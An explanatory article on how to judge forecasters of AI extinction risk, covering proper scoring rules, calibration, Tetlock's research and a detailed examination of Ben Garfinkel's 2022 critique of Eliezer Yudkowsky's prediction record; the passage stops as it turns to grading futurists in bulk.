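# Judging AI-risk forecasters: explicit forecasts compared with predictions inferred from past writing

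## What a forecasting record is and how forecasts are scored

People who work on artificial intelligence (AI) give estimates from well under 1% to above 90% for the chance that it will cause human extinction. *Here's how AI could kill us all* (Scribner, 2026) gathers several of these estimates. Roman Yampolskiy, a computer scientist who works on AI safety, has put the chance at 99.99%. Dario Amodei, the chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, has given 10% to 25% for a catastrophic outcome. Yann LeCun, who founded AMI Labs, regards any figure as a wild guess but thinks the event is far less likely than a nuclear holocaust. Insiders call such a number a "p(doom)". Some use "doom" to mean only extinction, while others include the collapse of civilization or the loss of human control over society.

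Surveys show a similar spread. In December 2024 the research group AI Impacts asked AI researchers for the probability that AI will cause human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe loss of human power. The median answer was 10% and the mean was 18.3%, according to Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), a Hungarian news report. The middle half of the answers ran from 1% to 25%. In *Which Experts Should You Trust on AI Doom?*, Hanania takes this to mean that the field cannot agree on anything, and wonders what a non-expert should do with the numbers.

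Readers cannot wait to see which forecasts were right, because nobody will be left to compare them if the event happens, and governments and companies will have to act long before anyone can confirm that it did not. Outsiders also cannot check the reasoning behind the numbers. Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks whose own estimate is 10% to 20%, said in an interview quoted by Scribner that people who give such figures are reporting a gut feeling. Readers therefore turn to a forecaster's track record, which is the evidence from past predictions of how accurate that person's judgments are.

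### Two ways to check a record

In reconstruction, a reader goes through someone's old essays, interviews and debates, picks out passages that imply something about the future, decides what each one predicted, and compares it with what happened. These predictions are implicit because the reader infers them from text that usually gives no probability, date or rule for deciding the outcome. The method can cover decades of past statements and people who have never agreed to give numerical forecasts. It was central to a 2022 dispute over Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the earliest writers to warn of extinction from AI. But the reader selects and interprets the passages after learning how things turned out. This makes the method prone to hindsight bias, the tendency to overestimate, once an outcome is known, how predictable it was or how well someone predicted it.

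Elicitation, by contrast, means writing a set of questions about the future, asking people for explicit forecasts, and waiting for the outcomes. Ezra Karger, research director of the Forecasting Research Institute, argued for this in an interview with Rodriguez and Harris (2024), *Ezra Karger on what superforecasters and experts think about existential risks*. He said that policymakers who debate AI risk already rely on forecasts but rarely state them, so others cannot tell what assumptions they start from. He compared the work to the regular surveys in which economists have stated their expectations of inflation and growth since the 1960s. Elicitation has drawbacks, because questions take years to resolve, only willing people take part, and wording greatly affects the forecasts. AI Impacts asked some researchers when machines would do every task better and more cheaply than humans, and others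 when it would be possible to automate every occupation. Portfolio reports that respondents gave even odds of the first by 2042 and of the second by 2098. Karger also conceded that researchers do not know how to elicit good forecasts of very unlikely events, which many people consider extinction to be.

Most explicit forecasts about AI come from tournaments or ongoing platforms. Metaculus is one such platform, a website that publishes questions, collects probabilities from its users and scores them when the questions settle. According to *A primer on the Metaculus scoring rule* (Aguirre, 2021), thousands of forecasters made hundreds of thousands of forecasts there in its first six years. Metaculus combines users' forecasts on each question into a "Community Prediction", a median that gives more weight to recent forecasts. In a forecasting tournament, organizers put one set of questions to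 a group of people over a fixed period and rank them by score, sometimes with prizes.

### What makes a forecast scorable

Nobody can score the prediction that governments will soon rein in AI. "Soon" sets no deadline, so the prediction can never be proved wrong. "Rein in" could mean a ban or just a reporting requirement. The sentence also doesn't show how confident the writer was. To be scorable, a forecast needs a probability (or a range, for a quantity), a deadline, and resolution criteria, which are written rules for what counts as the event happening and which source decides. The forecaster also has to put all of this on record before the event.

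Whether a forecast counts as correct can depend on the exact criteria in the question, as a case from June 2026 shows. The Forecasting Research Institute asked AI experts and superforecasters (people chosen for their accuracy in earlier tournaments) when the United States, the United Kingdom or the European Union would restrict the initial public release of an AI system on safety grounds. The median answer in both groups was a 50% chance by 2030. On June 12, two days after the survey closed, the US government suspended foreign nationals' access to two of Anthropic's models, Mythos 5 and Fable 5. The institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* explains that the suspension did not count because the models were already out and the question was about initial release. A reader inferring predictions from an essay that foresaw governments holding AI back would very likely have counted the same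 event as a correct prediction. Strict criteria protect against such generous scoring, but a question may sometimes be resolved on a technicality even though the forecaster was right about the substance.

### The Brier and logarithmic scores

Once a question has settled, a scoring rule turns the stated probability and the outcome into a number. The probability the forecaster gave to the event is p, and the outcome y is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. Two rules are used most often, and the review *Proper scoring rules for estimation and forecast evaluation* (2025) traces one to Brier in 1950 and the other to Good in 1952.

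Brier score = (p − y)²

Logarithmic score = ln(p) if the event happened, ln(1 − p) if it did not

Brier and logarithmic scores are both averaged over all the questions a person answered. The Brier score ranges from 0, which is perfect, to 1, the worst possible. Higher logarithmic scores are better, and the best possible is 0.

Take two people who forecast the same event, one at 0.9 and the other at 0.6.

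| Forecast | Brier, event happens | Brier, it does not | Log, event happens | Log, it does not |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.01 | 0.81 | −0.11 | −2.30 |
| 0.6 | 0.16 | 0.36 | −0.51 | −0.92 |

Under the Brier score, a forecast of 0.9 scores a little better than a forecast of 0.6 if the event happens and much worse if it does not. The two score equally well on average when the true chance of the event is 75%. If the true chance is higher, 0.9 is the better forecast, and if it is lower, 0.6 is, whether or not the event happens.

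Statisticians call both rules "proper", which means that forecasters get the best average score by stating what they actually believe. Many natural rules are not proper. Metaculus' *Scores FAQ* gives the example of a rule under which the score is the probability the forecaster gave to whatever happened. If the question is whether a fair die will land on six, the honest answer of about 17% scores 0.72 on average, while an answer of 5% scores 0.80. Because this rule rewards exaggeration, a table of the best scorers would fill up with people who overstate their confidence.

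A line of algebra shows why the Brier score removes the temptation. Let q be what the forecaster really believes and p what the forecaster states. The expected penalty is

q(1 − p)² + (1 − q)p² = (p − q)² + q(1 − q).

The last term depends only on the event's uncertainty, so the forecaster cannot change it. The term (p − q)² is smallest, at zero, when p equals q. Someone who believes the probability is 0.6 and states 0.6 therefore expects a penalty of 0.24, an example that *Probabilistic coherence and proper scoring rules* (2007) works through. If the same person states 0.9 to sound decisive, the expected penalty rises to 0.33. The expected logarithmic score is q ln(p) + (1 − q) ln(1 − p), and setting its slope with respect to p to zero also gives p = q.

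*Truthful Elicitation of Imprecise Forecasts* (2025) notes that the argument assumes an expert who maximises expected reward, which here means average score, and whose belief is precise enough to state as a single probability. A commentator who gains more from attention than from accuracy lacks this incentive to be honest, and many people would deny having an exact probability for the end of the world.

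Counting hits and misses is a weaker measure than either score. If a grader treats every forecast above 50% as a "yes" and counts how many came true, forecasts of 51% and 99% get the same mark. *Evaluating Probabilistic Classifiers* (2023) classes this rule as proper but not strictly proper, which means that forecasters can't improve their expected score by misstating their probabilities, but many misstated probabilities would score equally well. Implicit predictions usually have no probability attached, so a grader working from old texts can often only count hits and misses.

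The choice between the Brier score and the logarithmic score matters most for rare events. If one forecaster gives an event a 1% chance, another gives it 0.1%, and it does not happen, their Brier scores are 0.0001 and 0.000001, a difference too small to matter in an average. If the event does happen, both Brier scores are close to 1. The logarithmic scores are then clearly different, at −4.6 for the first forecaster and −6.9 for the second, and a forecaster who said 0% scores minus infinity. Metaculus prefers logarithmic scores for this reason, since it wants to forecast consequential unlikely events. To keep scores finite, the site accepts only forecasts from 0.1% to 99.9%, so a user who thinks a catastrophe is much less likely than one in a thousand cannot record that view there.

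### Calibration and discrimination

A good average score can come from two abilities. Calibration is the ability to give probabilities that match how often events happen. When a calibrated forecaster gives events a 70% chance, about 70% of them happen. Discrimination is the ability to tell likely events from unlikely ones by giving them different probabilities.

A forecaster can be perfectly calibrated with no discrimination. If 30 of 100 questions resolve yes, a forecaster who answers 30% every time is perfectly calibrated but gives no information about which events are more likely. The average Brier score is 0.21. A second forecaster answers 60% on 40 of the questions, 24 of which resolve yes, and 10% on the other 60, 6 of which resolve yes. This forecaster is just as well calibrated but gets a better score, 0.15, entirely because of discrimination.

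A cautious forecaster who always stays near the historical frequency will look respectable on a calibration chart but may have no insight into AI. Someone with real insight can be badly calibrated, because they pick out the right developments but are far too sure of each. A critic who lists that second forecaster's overconfident misses and an admirer who lists their surprising hits may both be right.

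### Comparing people

An average score means little unless it is compared with the score of someone who answered the same questions. A forecaster who answers only questions with near-certain outcomes can get a Brier score close to 0, while a better forecaster who answers questions with even odds will average about 0.25. *Scoring Rules*, a reference entry on the AI Alignment Forum, lists this among the problems with raw averages. One remedy is to compare each forecast with other people's forecasts on the same question. Metaculus does this with its Peer score, which is the average difference between a person's logarithmic score and everybody else's, multiplied by 100. However, this encourages people to answer only questions where they think they know more than the crowd.

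Timing can also distort a comparison. A question such as "will this happen before 2030?" can resolve early only if the answer is yes, so a record checked before the deadline will contain too many yeses. This makes forecasters who expected fast change look better than they should. Metaculus corrects for this by averaging scores over the full period a question was meant to stay open, counting the days after an early resolution as zero. Reconstructions of what people said about AI have no such correction built in, and many of the predictions they cover are still open.

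A single result is weak evidence, even on a question both forecasters answered. The likelihood ratio measures how weak: it is the probability of an observation under one hypothesis divided by its probability under another. Suppose one view of AI implies a 90% chance of some event next year and a rival view implies 60%. If the event happens, the ratio is 0.9/0.6, or 1.5 in favour of the first view, and a reader who began with even odds should move to 60% confidence in that view. If it does not happen, the ratio is 0.1/0.4, or four to one against the first view, and the same reader should move to 20%. The natural logarithm of the ratio is the difference between the two logarithmic scores in the table above, so comparing those scores is the same calculation as weighing the evidence. The number of questions needed for a fair comparison depends on ratios like these.

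An event that both sides considered equally likely has a likelihood ratio of 1 and should not change anyone's mind, however striking it seemed. A decade without a catastrophe is only weak evidence for mild worry over moderate worry. Someone who gave a 10% chance of catastrophe in that decade gave a 90% chance of safety, and someone who gave 1% gave 99%, so the ratio is only 1.1.

### Tetlock's study of expert judgment

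Much of the demand for scored forecasts goes back to the psychologist Philip Tetlock and his book *Expert Political Judgment*, first published in 2005. According to the Long Now Foundation (2007), Tetlock had seen partisans on all sides fall into "ideologically induced insanity" and wanted a way to keep score. He recruited 284 experts and followed their forecasts for almost 20 years. Collins, in *Expert Political judgment*, explains that each question had three possible outcomes, for instance that a government would lose, keep or strengthen its position at the next election, and the expert spread ten points among them. The Long Now Foundation gives a total of 28,000 forecasts, while WNYC Studios' *The Guessing Game* gives more than 82,000 predictions. The totals probably differ because each forecast consisted of three ratings.

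The main finding was that the experts were overconfident. Tetlock told Knowledge at Wharton in *Wharton's Philip Tetlock discusses his book, 'Expert Political Judgment'* that when the experts were 90% sure of something, it happened about 70% of the time. A person who says 90% about events that happen 70% of the time averages a Brier score of 0.25, which is no better than answering 50% to every question.

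Collins, in *Tetlock's Expert Political Judgment*, writes that the experts in Tetlock's book forecast badly, but that non-experts did worse and simple algorithms did better. This differs from the common reading that the book proves experts know nothing about the future. Tetlock also found that some experts forecast better than others. Borrowing an old Greek contrast, he divided them into foxes, who know many things, and hedgehogs, who know one big thing, and the foxes forecast better. *Foxes vs Hedgehogs*, a summary on the blog Overcoming Bias, reports that the best foxes' predictions explained 20% of the variance in outcomes, while the worst hedgehogs' explained less than 7%. It also reports that hedgehogs did worse inside their own field than outside it.

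Many prominent figures on both sides of the AI debate have one big idea, like Tetlock's hedgehogs, who included both prophets of environmental doom and "boomsters". His results give only a weak reason to mark down any particular thinker on AI, because they are averages over hundreds of people answering questions about elections and growth rates.

In 2011 IARPA, a research agency of the US intelligence community, launched much larger tournaments, and Tetlock's group took part. The results suggested to him that forecasting talent can be identified and trained. The term "superforecaster" comes from that work and refers to people who proved accurate, mostly on questions that settled within about a year. *Announcing "Forecasting Existential Risks"* describes a tournament on human extinction that the Forecasting Research Institute ran from June to October 2022 with both superforecasters and specialists.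 Some of its questions will not settle until 2100.

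## Inferring a record from past writing: the case of Eliezer Yudkowsky

Eliezer Yudkowsky has written about advanced AI since the 1990s. He co-founded the organization now called the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). He and the philosopher Nick Bostrom did more than anyone else to develop and spread the argument that AI could kill everyone. His April 2022 essay "Death with Dignity" treated humanity's survival as very unlikely and alarmed many readers.

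Ben Garfinkel, a researcher who had already published criticisms of the standard arguments for AI risk, responded two months later in *On Deference and Yudkowsky's AI Risk Estimates* (2022). He put the chance of an existential catastrophe from misaligned AI (AI whose goals conflict with human interests) at a few percent this century. He thought readers were deferring to Yudkowsky, giving weight to his conclusion more because of his reputation than because of his arguments. Garfinkel reviewed two decades of Yudkowsky's writing and listed six examples of what he considered overconfidence. He concluded that the record was mixed at best, and that Yudkowsky's estimate of AI risk deserved no more weight than that of any other smart person who had thought about the subject for a long time. A forum user called Jotto999 had recently published an overlapping criticism.

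Several well-known AI researchers discussed Garfinkel's post at length on the Effective Altruism Forum. They read the same texts but disagreed about what Yudkowsky had predicted and whether he had been right. Only some of the six examples contain a prediction that events could prove right or wrong.

### Nanotechnology by 2010

In the late 1990s Yudkowsky expected engineers to develop machines that could build almost anything atom by atom. He noted that Eric Drexler, the leading authority on the idea, expected this around 2013, but his own guess was "no later than 2010". He also wrote of a "virtual certainty of deliberate misuse" and hoped that superhuman AI would arrive first. Garfinkel reads the essay as a prediction that nanotechnology would appear by 2010 and would cause human extinction by default. He adds that this belief was a large part of the reason for founding the institute that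 became MIRI.

The date was wrong. The prediction of extinction is harder to score because it depended on a technology that never arrived. A MIRI employee in the discussion pointed out that "virtual certainty of deliberate misuse" could mean that somebody would kill everyone, or only that somebody would do some harm. Yudkowsky called the technology powerful enough to destroy the planet, which supports Garfinkel's reading but doesn't prove it. The wording of the essay also changed over time. Garfinkel quotes a version that gives Drexler's date as 2013, while the MIRI employee quotes one that gives it as 2015.

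One participant objected that survival can never count against a forecast of extinction, since nobody would be around to record the forecast as correct. Another answered with a story about two captives, one of whom is sure that a device across the room is a bomb with a 50% chance of exploding every minute. After twelve hours without an explosion, the other captive has very good reason to doubt him, even though an explosion would have killed them both. The objector conceded that survival counts as evidence.

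### Superhuman AI from a small team

In 2001 Yudkowsky's institute expected its own AI to surpass humans "sometime between 2005 and 2020, probably around 2008 or 2010". Garfinkel rightly treats this as a second clear miss, since the whole range has now passed. He also cites technical work from the same period as evidence that Yudkowsky overrated his own insights. One example is Flare, a programming language described in its documentation as able to solve problems no other language realistically could. Another is LOGI, a theory of general intelligence. In 2005 Yudkowsky wrote that a successor to LOGI might let the institute build AI with fewer people, provided they were brilliant. Garfinkel admits that he had not properly read the LOGI paper and judges it mainly by the lack of later work building on it.

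Oliver Habryka, who runs the discussion site LessWrong, replied that the institute had called its date "only a guess". He thought the range looked more like a 70% interval than a 90% one. A calibrated forecaster's 70% intervals miss three times in ten, so one miss would be weak evidence of poor calibration. The MIRI employee agreed that the original was much more hedged than Garfinkel's summary, but still found it overconfident because it assumed the institute's first idea would work.

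Yudkowsky gave several dates for superhuman AI in these years, not all of them as forecasts. In *The Plan to Singularity*, Yudkowsky (2000) said he was describing how to change the future, not projecting its course. He used "Singularity" to mean the creation of an intelligence smarter than humans. His target for finishing the project was 2010, preferably 2005, and he added that this was not the most likely date. AI Impacts' *List of Analyses of Time to Human-Level AI* takes another date, 2021, from an essay he wrote in 1996.

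| Year of text | Date given | What the date was |
|---|---|---|
| 1996 | 2021 | The result of a calculation from hardware growth |
| 1999 | 2020 | His "most realistic estimate" for a self-improving AI |
| 2000 | 2010, preferably 2005 | A target for finishing the project |
| 2001 | 2005 to 2020, probably 2008 or 2010 | A guess about the institute's own AI |

A critic can choose 2010 from this table and an admirer 2021. One participant in the discussion quoted the 1999 estimate as a bad prediction, while another, writing about 24 years after Yudkowsky made it, called it a good one. The second argued that almost everyone else in 1999 would have given superhuman AI almost no chance of arriving in the 2020s, whereas someone whose middle estimate was 2020 must have given it a substantial chance. Yudkowsky had not stated a probability for any period, so his defender had to supply one and suggested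 15% for 2025 to 2030.

A mailing-list message from about 2001, *Re: What's in store for 2008?*, shows how Yudkowsky arrived at his earlier dates. He had cut his estimate of the computing power needed for human-level intelligence by a factor of a thousand to ten thousand. He also thought that nanotechnology had advanced much faster than he had expected. Finally, he had started asking when he would have to act to finish something before the Singularity, which gives an earlier date than asking when the Singularity is most likely to happen. But the first two reasons are judgments about technology, and the one about nanotechnology proved badly wrong. The message therefore supports Garfinkel's view that Yudkowsky expected change too soon, even though some of the dates were only targets.

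### Youth and disavowal

Yudkowsky was about 17 when he wrote most of the nanotechnology essay, about 20 when he last updated it, and 21 when the institute published its guess. He later disowned everything he had written before about 2003. Habryka compared the criticism to digging up somebody's high-school essays. At school, Habryka had believed that any given nuclear power plant was quite likely to explode in a given year. Garfinkel replied that very few people of that age conclude that a new technology will probably kill everyone within a decade and then start an organization to deal with it. The old belief also closely resembles Yudkowsky's present one about AI. The MIRI employee counted the same facts in Yudkowsky's favour, because he had acted on what he believed.

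Participants also argued about the disavowal. One said that a disowned prediction still belongs in the record. Habryka answered that people who visibly learn from their mistakes deserve more trust. Both can be true, because the first claim is about Yudkowsky's past accuracy and the second is about his likely accuracy now. Garfinkel's sixth example is that Yudkowsky never acknowledged his misses. The MIRI employee pointed to Yudkowsky's 20,000-word series of essays examining his early errors. Garfinkel knew of the essays, but thought they mostly explained why Yudkowsky had been slow to worry about misaligned AI. He had not found a passage in which Yudkowsky said he had been wrong to expect extinction from nanotechnology and described what that taught him about forecasting.

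Habryka quoted one passage that he read as such an admission, though he conceded that it was obscure. He also noted that Yudkowsky still held the later views on Garfinkel's list and could not honestly apologize for them. The sixth example adds little evidence of its own, because it depends on how complete an apology a reader expects for the early misses and on whether Yudkowsky was wrong in the later views.

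### The 2008 debate with Robin Hanson

In 2008 Yudkowsky debated the economist Robin Hanson about what would happen once an AI could improve itself. In a book that collects the debate, they discuss an imaginary company, UberTool, that plans to improve its own tools until it can enter and dominate most industries. Hanson asks what would convince an investor that the company had even a tiny chance. Yudkowsky answers that it would need something comparable to the invention of animal or human brains. He thought an AI able to rewrite itself could be such an invention.

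Yudkowsky borrowed the phrase "a brain in a box in a basement" to describe his typical scenario, in which a small team has a few deep insights and writes an AI smart enough to reprogram itself, and the AI then improves explosively. Garfinkel reads this as a confident prediction that progress would be sudden, happen in one place and need little computing power. He sees the following decade as evidence against it, because AI progress depended on huge amounts of computing power and data. Hanson had argued in the debate that Yudkowsky underrated both.

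Garfinkel also says that Yudkowsky thought economic output could plausibly grow by twenty orders of magnitude (twenty factors of ten) in little more than a week. According to a footnote in Garfinkel's post, Hanson suggested the figure, and Yudkowsky replied that it didn't sound right, except perhaps at the very end, after the AI had nanotechnology. He expected some years of work to bring the AI to a critical point, then two to six orders of magnitude of improvement before nanotechnology, and more after that. Garfinkel answers that the prediction would be extreme even at ten orders of magnitude. This is fair, but readers who skip the footnote will think Yudkowsky made a stronger prediction than he did.

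Garfinkel is as interested in Yudkowsky's reasons as in his conclusion. Yudkowsky argued that a human genome fits in less than a gigabyte, that the brain does not look very complicated compared with an operating system, and that a small change in brain architecture seems to separate humans from chimpanzees. Garfinkel replies that a short program might still need an enormous amount of computing power to learn anything. People could already have made this objection in 2008, so it avoids some of the hindsight bias of judging the debate after the success of deep learning, the method of training large neural networks on data.

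Other informed readers judged the debate differently. Gwern Branwen, an independent writer on AI, was amazed that anyone could think events had vindicated Hanson. Branwen argued that the programs behind deep learning are simple and general, that a few dozen lines of code can solve problems in many fields, and that small differences in code produce large differences in ability. He considered this close to what Yudkowsky had expected, whereas Hanson had favoured many small systems, each built by experts for one problem. Garfinkel conceded that Hanson had overrated specialized modules, and he now regards CYC, a project Hanson had praised, as a dead end.

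Habryka called Yudkowsky's position approximately correct. In support, he cited Paul Christiano, a prominent AI alignment researcher, as having said that Hanson's predictions looked particularly bad. Christiano replied in the same discussion that he had said this only about Hanson's predictions of when advanced AI would arrive. He thought the world looked more like Hanson's predictions on whether progress would be gradual and spread across many organizations. Habryka amended his comment. A well-informed reader had misreported a colleague's recent judgment, and the colleague was there to correct him. Readers who reconstruct the views behind a 1999 essay rarely get such a correction.

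The MIRI employee thought Yudkowsky had given too much probability to clean, understandable routes to human-level AI and too little to messy, brute-force ones, and so had underestimated the computing power required. He therefore ranked Yudkowsky below Shane Legg and Dario Amodei, who had foreseen more of deep learning's success, but still above Hanson. None of the scorers in the discussion denied that computing power had mattered a great deal. They disagreed about how much weight to give Yudkowsky's error about it relative to his expectation of simple, general programs, and nobody had set those weights in 2008.

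The debate is mainly about how fast AI will move from roughly human ability to far beyond it. Habryka summarized the views as weeks to months for Yudkowsky, a few years for Christiano and decades for Hanson. Christiano replied that neither debater had been concrete enough for him to say. Garfinkel put this example among the "somewhat disputable" ones and wrote only that the prediction seemed very likely to fail. The scores also tend to follow the scorers' present opinions about AI. Garfinkel, who put the risk at a few percent, marked Yudkowsky down, while Habryka, who put it above 50%, largely agreed with Yudkowsky. Each may have formed his view of the risk partly from the evidence he was now scoring. But people who already accept or reject Yudkowsky's estimate can't provide an independent check on it.

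### Opinions about arguments

Two of Garfinkel's examples concern how strong Yudkowsky thought certain arguments were. Yudkowsky recalls giving a probability of doom of around 50% in the early 2010s. Garfinkel thinks the arguments available then could not justify such a high number. Many of them depended on AI advancing extremely suddenly, and he reports that researchers later gave that scenario less weight. Habryka thought the arguments were sound and that 50% was, if anything, too low. He also denied that the arguments depended on a very sudden advance. Garfinkel cited a 2016 exchange in which Yudkowsky listed "rapid capability gain" among his premises. Habryka then accepted that the arguments depended on the advance taking somewhere between a week and ten years, but thought an advance over a year would be about as dangerous as one over a week.

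No event has settled whether 50% was right, so Garfinkel relies on researchers' later opinions, which can be used as evidence for or against Yudkowsky. Gwern observed that far more people took AI risk seriously in 2022 than when Yudkowsky began, and that most of the researchers who now disagreed with him about details would not be in the field without him. Garfinkel replied by imagining a forecaster who in 2020 gives a 50% chance of full-scale nuclear war within five years. After Russia invades Ukraine, other people raise their estimates, but these stay much closer to zero than to 50%. The forecaster noticed something important early but was probably still overconfident. The same reasoning limits Garfinkel's own use of researchers' opinions, because a shift away from sudden-advance scenarios does not show that those scenarios were improbable.

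It's also uncertain how much of the early insight was Yudkowsky's. One participant in the discussion cited a mailing-list exchange from December 1998 in which Yudkowsky argued that a superintelligent AI should choose its own morality. Bostrom replied that a machine could be highly intelligent without any motive to act morally. Bostrom's point later became a basic premise of the case for AI risk, and readers often credit it to Yudkowsky.

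Garfinkel's other example of this kind concerns "coherence arguments". These start from von Neumann and Morgenstern's theorem that anyone whose preferences meet certain consistency conditions acts as if maximizing the expected value of some quantity, called utility. Yudkowsky began a 2016 introductory talk on AI risk with such an argument. Garfinkel took him to be claiming that any intelligent AI will pursue a goal single-mindedly, and so will seek resources and power, which help with almost any goal. Garfinkel thought that Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher, had refuted that claim.

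Shah himself was more cautious. He confirmed that he rejected the step from intelligence to single-minded pursuit of a goal, but he thought Yudkowsky might have meant that people will build AIs to get things done, and that such AIs will probably have beliefs and goals that could turn out badly. Shah found that argument more plausible, though much less convincing than Yudkowsky seemed to. He thought the talk would probably lead listeners to the version he rejected, as similar talk had once led him. Habryka had spent more than five hours looking into the matter and did not think anyone at MIRI had argued for that version. Garfinkel later said he might remove the example.

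Another participant suggested adding Yudkowsky's overconfidence about the many-worlds interpretation of quantum mechanics to the examples. Christiano agreed that Yudkowsky was too confident, but did not consider this a matter of track record, because nothing had changed since Yudkowsky wrote and there was no objective outcome to compare his view with. This is a useful test, and by the same standard the coherence arguments and the 50% estimate do not belong in a track record either. They may still show poor judgment, but only to readers who have worked through the arguments and agree with Garfinkel, and those readers have less need of a track record.

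### How Garfinkel chose the examples

Garfinkel called his examples "cherry-picked" from the start and expected a full survey to look better for Yudkowsky. He defended the selection by arguing that Yudkowsky was already highly respected and often drew attention to his own successes. After the discussion, he explained more fully how he had chosen the examples. Some years earlier, he had read old papers, blog posts and mailing lists to learn the history of the field. He formed the impression that a dramatic and confident belief about technology had guided Yudkowsky's work at each stage of his career. When he wrote the post, he took the examples that immediately came to mind. He then realized that he could not show they were typical and did not want to spend the time on a thorough count, so he dropped the claim and added warnings.

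In the same account, Garfinkel conceded that he had not given enough support for his main conclusion about how much to defer to Yudkowsky. He still believed the record showed a strong bias toward dramatic and overconfident predictions. Habryka objected to the phrase "at each stage of his career" because the only two clear misses came from the same early stage.

Suppose events have settled 40 of a thinker's claims, and a critic publishes five of them, all misses. A reader trying to judge whether the thinker is right 60% or 80% of the time could draw very different conclusions from those five misses, depending on how the critic found them.

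| How the critic found the five misses | Likelihood ratio |
|---|---|
| Drew five claims at random, and all were misses | 32 to 1 in favour of 60% |
| Searched the 40 claims for five misses | 1.08 to 1 in favour of 60% |
| Checked all 40 claims and found no other misses | About 740 to 1 in favour of 80% |

If the predictions are drawn at random, the chance of five misses in a row is 0.4⁵, or about 1%, for the thinker who is right 60% of the time and 0.2⁵, or about 0.03%, for the thinker who is right 80% of the time. The first chance is 32 times the second, so a reader who started with even odds between the two hit rates should become 97% confident in the lower one.

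A critic who searches for misses can list five whenever the record contains at least that many. If the thinker has a 60% hit rate, 40 claims will include about 16 misses, and the chance of at least five is practically 100%. With an 80% hit rate, there will be about eight misses, and the chance of at least five is 92%. The likelihood ratio is 1/0.92, or about 1.08, so the list is very weak evidence and should move the same reader only from 50% to 52% confidence that the hit rate is 60%.

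If the critic checks everything and finds only five misses, the other 35 claims were hits. The ratio is then (0.4⁵ × 0.6³⁵)/(0.2⁵ × 0.8³⁵), which is about 1 to 740. Five misses out of 40 claims are strong evidence of a good record, even though the list of misses looked damaging on its own. A critic can make such a list far more informative by also reporting how many claims they checked.

The number of claims matters too. If the thinker had made only ten, a critic would find at least five misses 37% of the time under the lower hit rate and 3% of the time under the higher one, a ratio of about 11 to 1. Failures in a short record are therefore stronger evidence of poor judgment than the same number in a long one. Yudkowsky has published so much that anyone who searches his work will find some failures, however good his judgment is.

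The calculation treats every miss as equal and every claim as independent. Garfinkel could object to the first assumption, because he was looking for serious errors, and few people ever forecast human extinction within about a decade. If, to use invented numbers, 30% of writers who tend to exaggerate and 10% of careful writers leave behind an error of that size, then finding one is 3 to 1 evidence that the writer tends to exaggerate, even if the critic searched for it. Nobody in the discussion measured the real percentages. Habryka was confident that he could write a more damaging post about any other leading figure in effective altruism, the movement whose members Garfinkel was addressing. If he was right, the true ratio is close to 1.

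Treating the nanotechnology date and the AI date as independent errors makes Garfinkel's case look stronger than it is. Yudkowsky gave both dates within the same few years, and both reflected a belief that technology was accelerating, so they are closer to one error than to two.

An admirer's list of successes has the same weakness as a critic's list of failures. With 40 claims to choose from, five hits are practically certain under either hit rate, so they don't help determine which rate is correct. One participant in the discussion asked what Yudkowsky's record would look like without cherry-picking, but nobody produced such a record. The main answer was that he had taken AI risk seriously when almost nobody else did.

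### Quiet writers and stated probabilities

Richard Ngo, an AI safety researcher, objected that Garfinkel's method favours people who say little. He argued that if nobody could write a similar post about another expert, it is probably because that expert never made any big claims. He called a mixed record "the price of entry" for people who open up a new subject. Garfinkel replied that he accepted Yudkowsky was an original thinker but was asking whether his probabilities were reliable, which is a different question. This answers the charge that Garfinkel undervalued Yudkowsky's ideas, but it doesn't help a reader choose between Yudkowsky and someone with no record, because an expert who has published nothing checkable may be just as overconfident in private.

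Ngo also pointed out that people mean different things by the probabilities they state. A personal credence is the probability that someone's own reasoning gives. An all-things-considered credence also takes into account the opinions of others, including people who disagree. Writers differ in which they usually state, and old texts rarely make it clear. Ngo said that a reader judging by tone can't tell whether Yudkowsky reasons worse than his colleagues or leaves their opinions out of his numbers.

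Suppose two researchers each conclude from their own reasoning that a breakthrough has a 90% chance of happening by a certain year, while their colleagues' estimates average 20%. One publishes 90%. The other gives the colleagues' average equal weight and publishes 55%. If the breakthrough doesn't happen by then, their Brier scores are 0.81 and about 0.30. If it does, the scores are 0.01 and about 0.20. A grader who treats both published numbers as personal credences will wrongly conclude that one researcher's own reasoning was better than the other's.

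The difference in scores still matters to readers who plan to adopt a published number as it stands. Garfinkel worried about these readers, and they have reason to be wary of a writer who leaves out other people's doubts. But readers who combine several experts' opinions would count the colleagues' views twice if they added them separately, because the 55% figure already includes them. Ngo feared that this could lead people to defer to others who were themselves deferring, while those who reasoned independently in public lost influence because of a few cherry-picked errors.

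Participants disagreed about what Yudkowsky believed in 2022. Shah used a 99.99% chance of doom, which he had heard second-hand. Another guessed about 95%, and explained that Yudkowsky used figures like 99.99% for the chance of doom "without miracles", meaning if his own claims were not too pessimistic. A third inferred 96% to 98% from an anonymous survey answer written in a style like Yudkowsky's, though the person who ran the survey did not know who wrote it. If humanity survives, a forecast of 95% will get a logarithmic score of −3.0 and one of 99.99% will get −9.2.

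## Grading futurists' old predictions in bulk

When a critic lists a few failed predictions, as Garfinkel did, readers can't tell how accurate the forecaster's other predictions were. Grading every prediction would solve this problem. Several researchers have tried this with futurists, writers known for describing the technology of coming decades, because many of their predictions can now be checked.

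Bulk grading applies reconstruction to every statement about the future in a body of text, such as one book or all of an author's essays. The researcher supplies a date and a definite meaning wherever the author gave none, graders mark each prediction, and the researcher counts the marks to get a hit rate. Every step before the counting requires judgment, and those judgments strongly affect the hit rate. Ray Kurzweil, an American inventor who expects an AI to pass as human by 2029, has received hit rates from 7% to 94%.

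### Asimov, Clarke and Heinlein

The economist Tyler Cowen challenged people who make long-range claims about AI by asking how good past thinkers were at predicting the future, leaving aside those who are famous because they got some big things right. In *The Track Record of Futurists Seems ... Fine*, Holden Karnofsky describes an attempt to answer him. Karnofsky was then co-chief executive of Open Philanthropy, a grant-making foundation, and had argued that advanced AI could make this the most important century for humanity.

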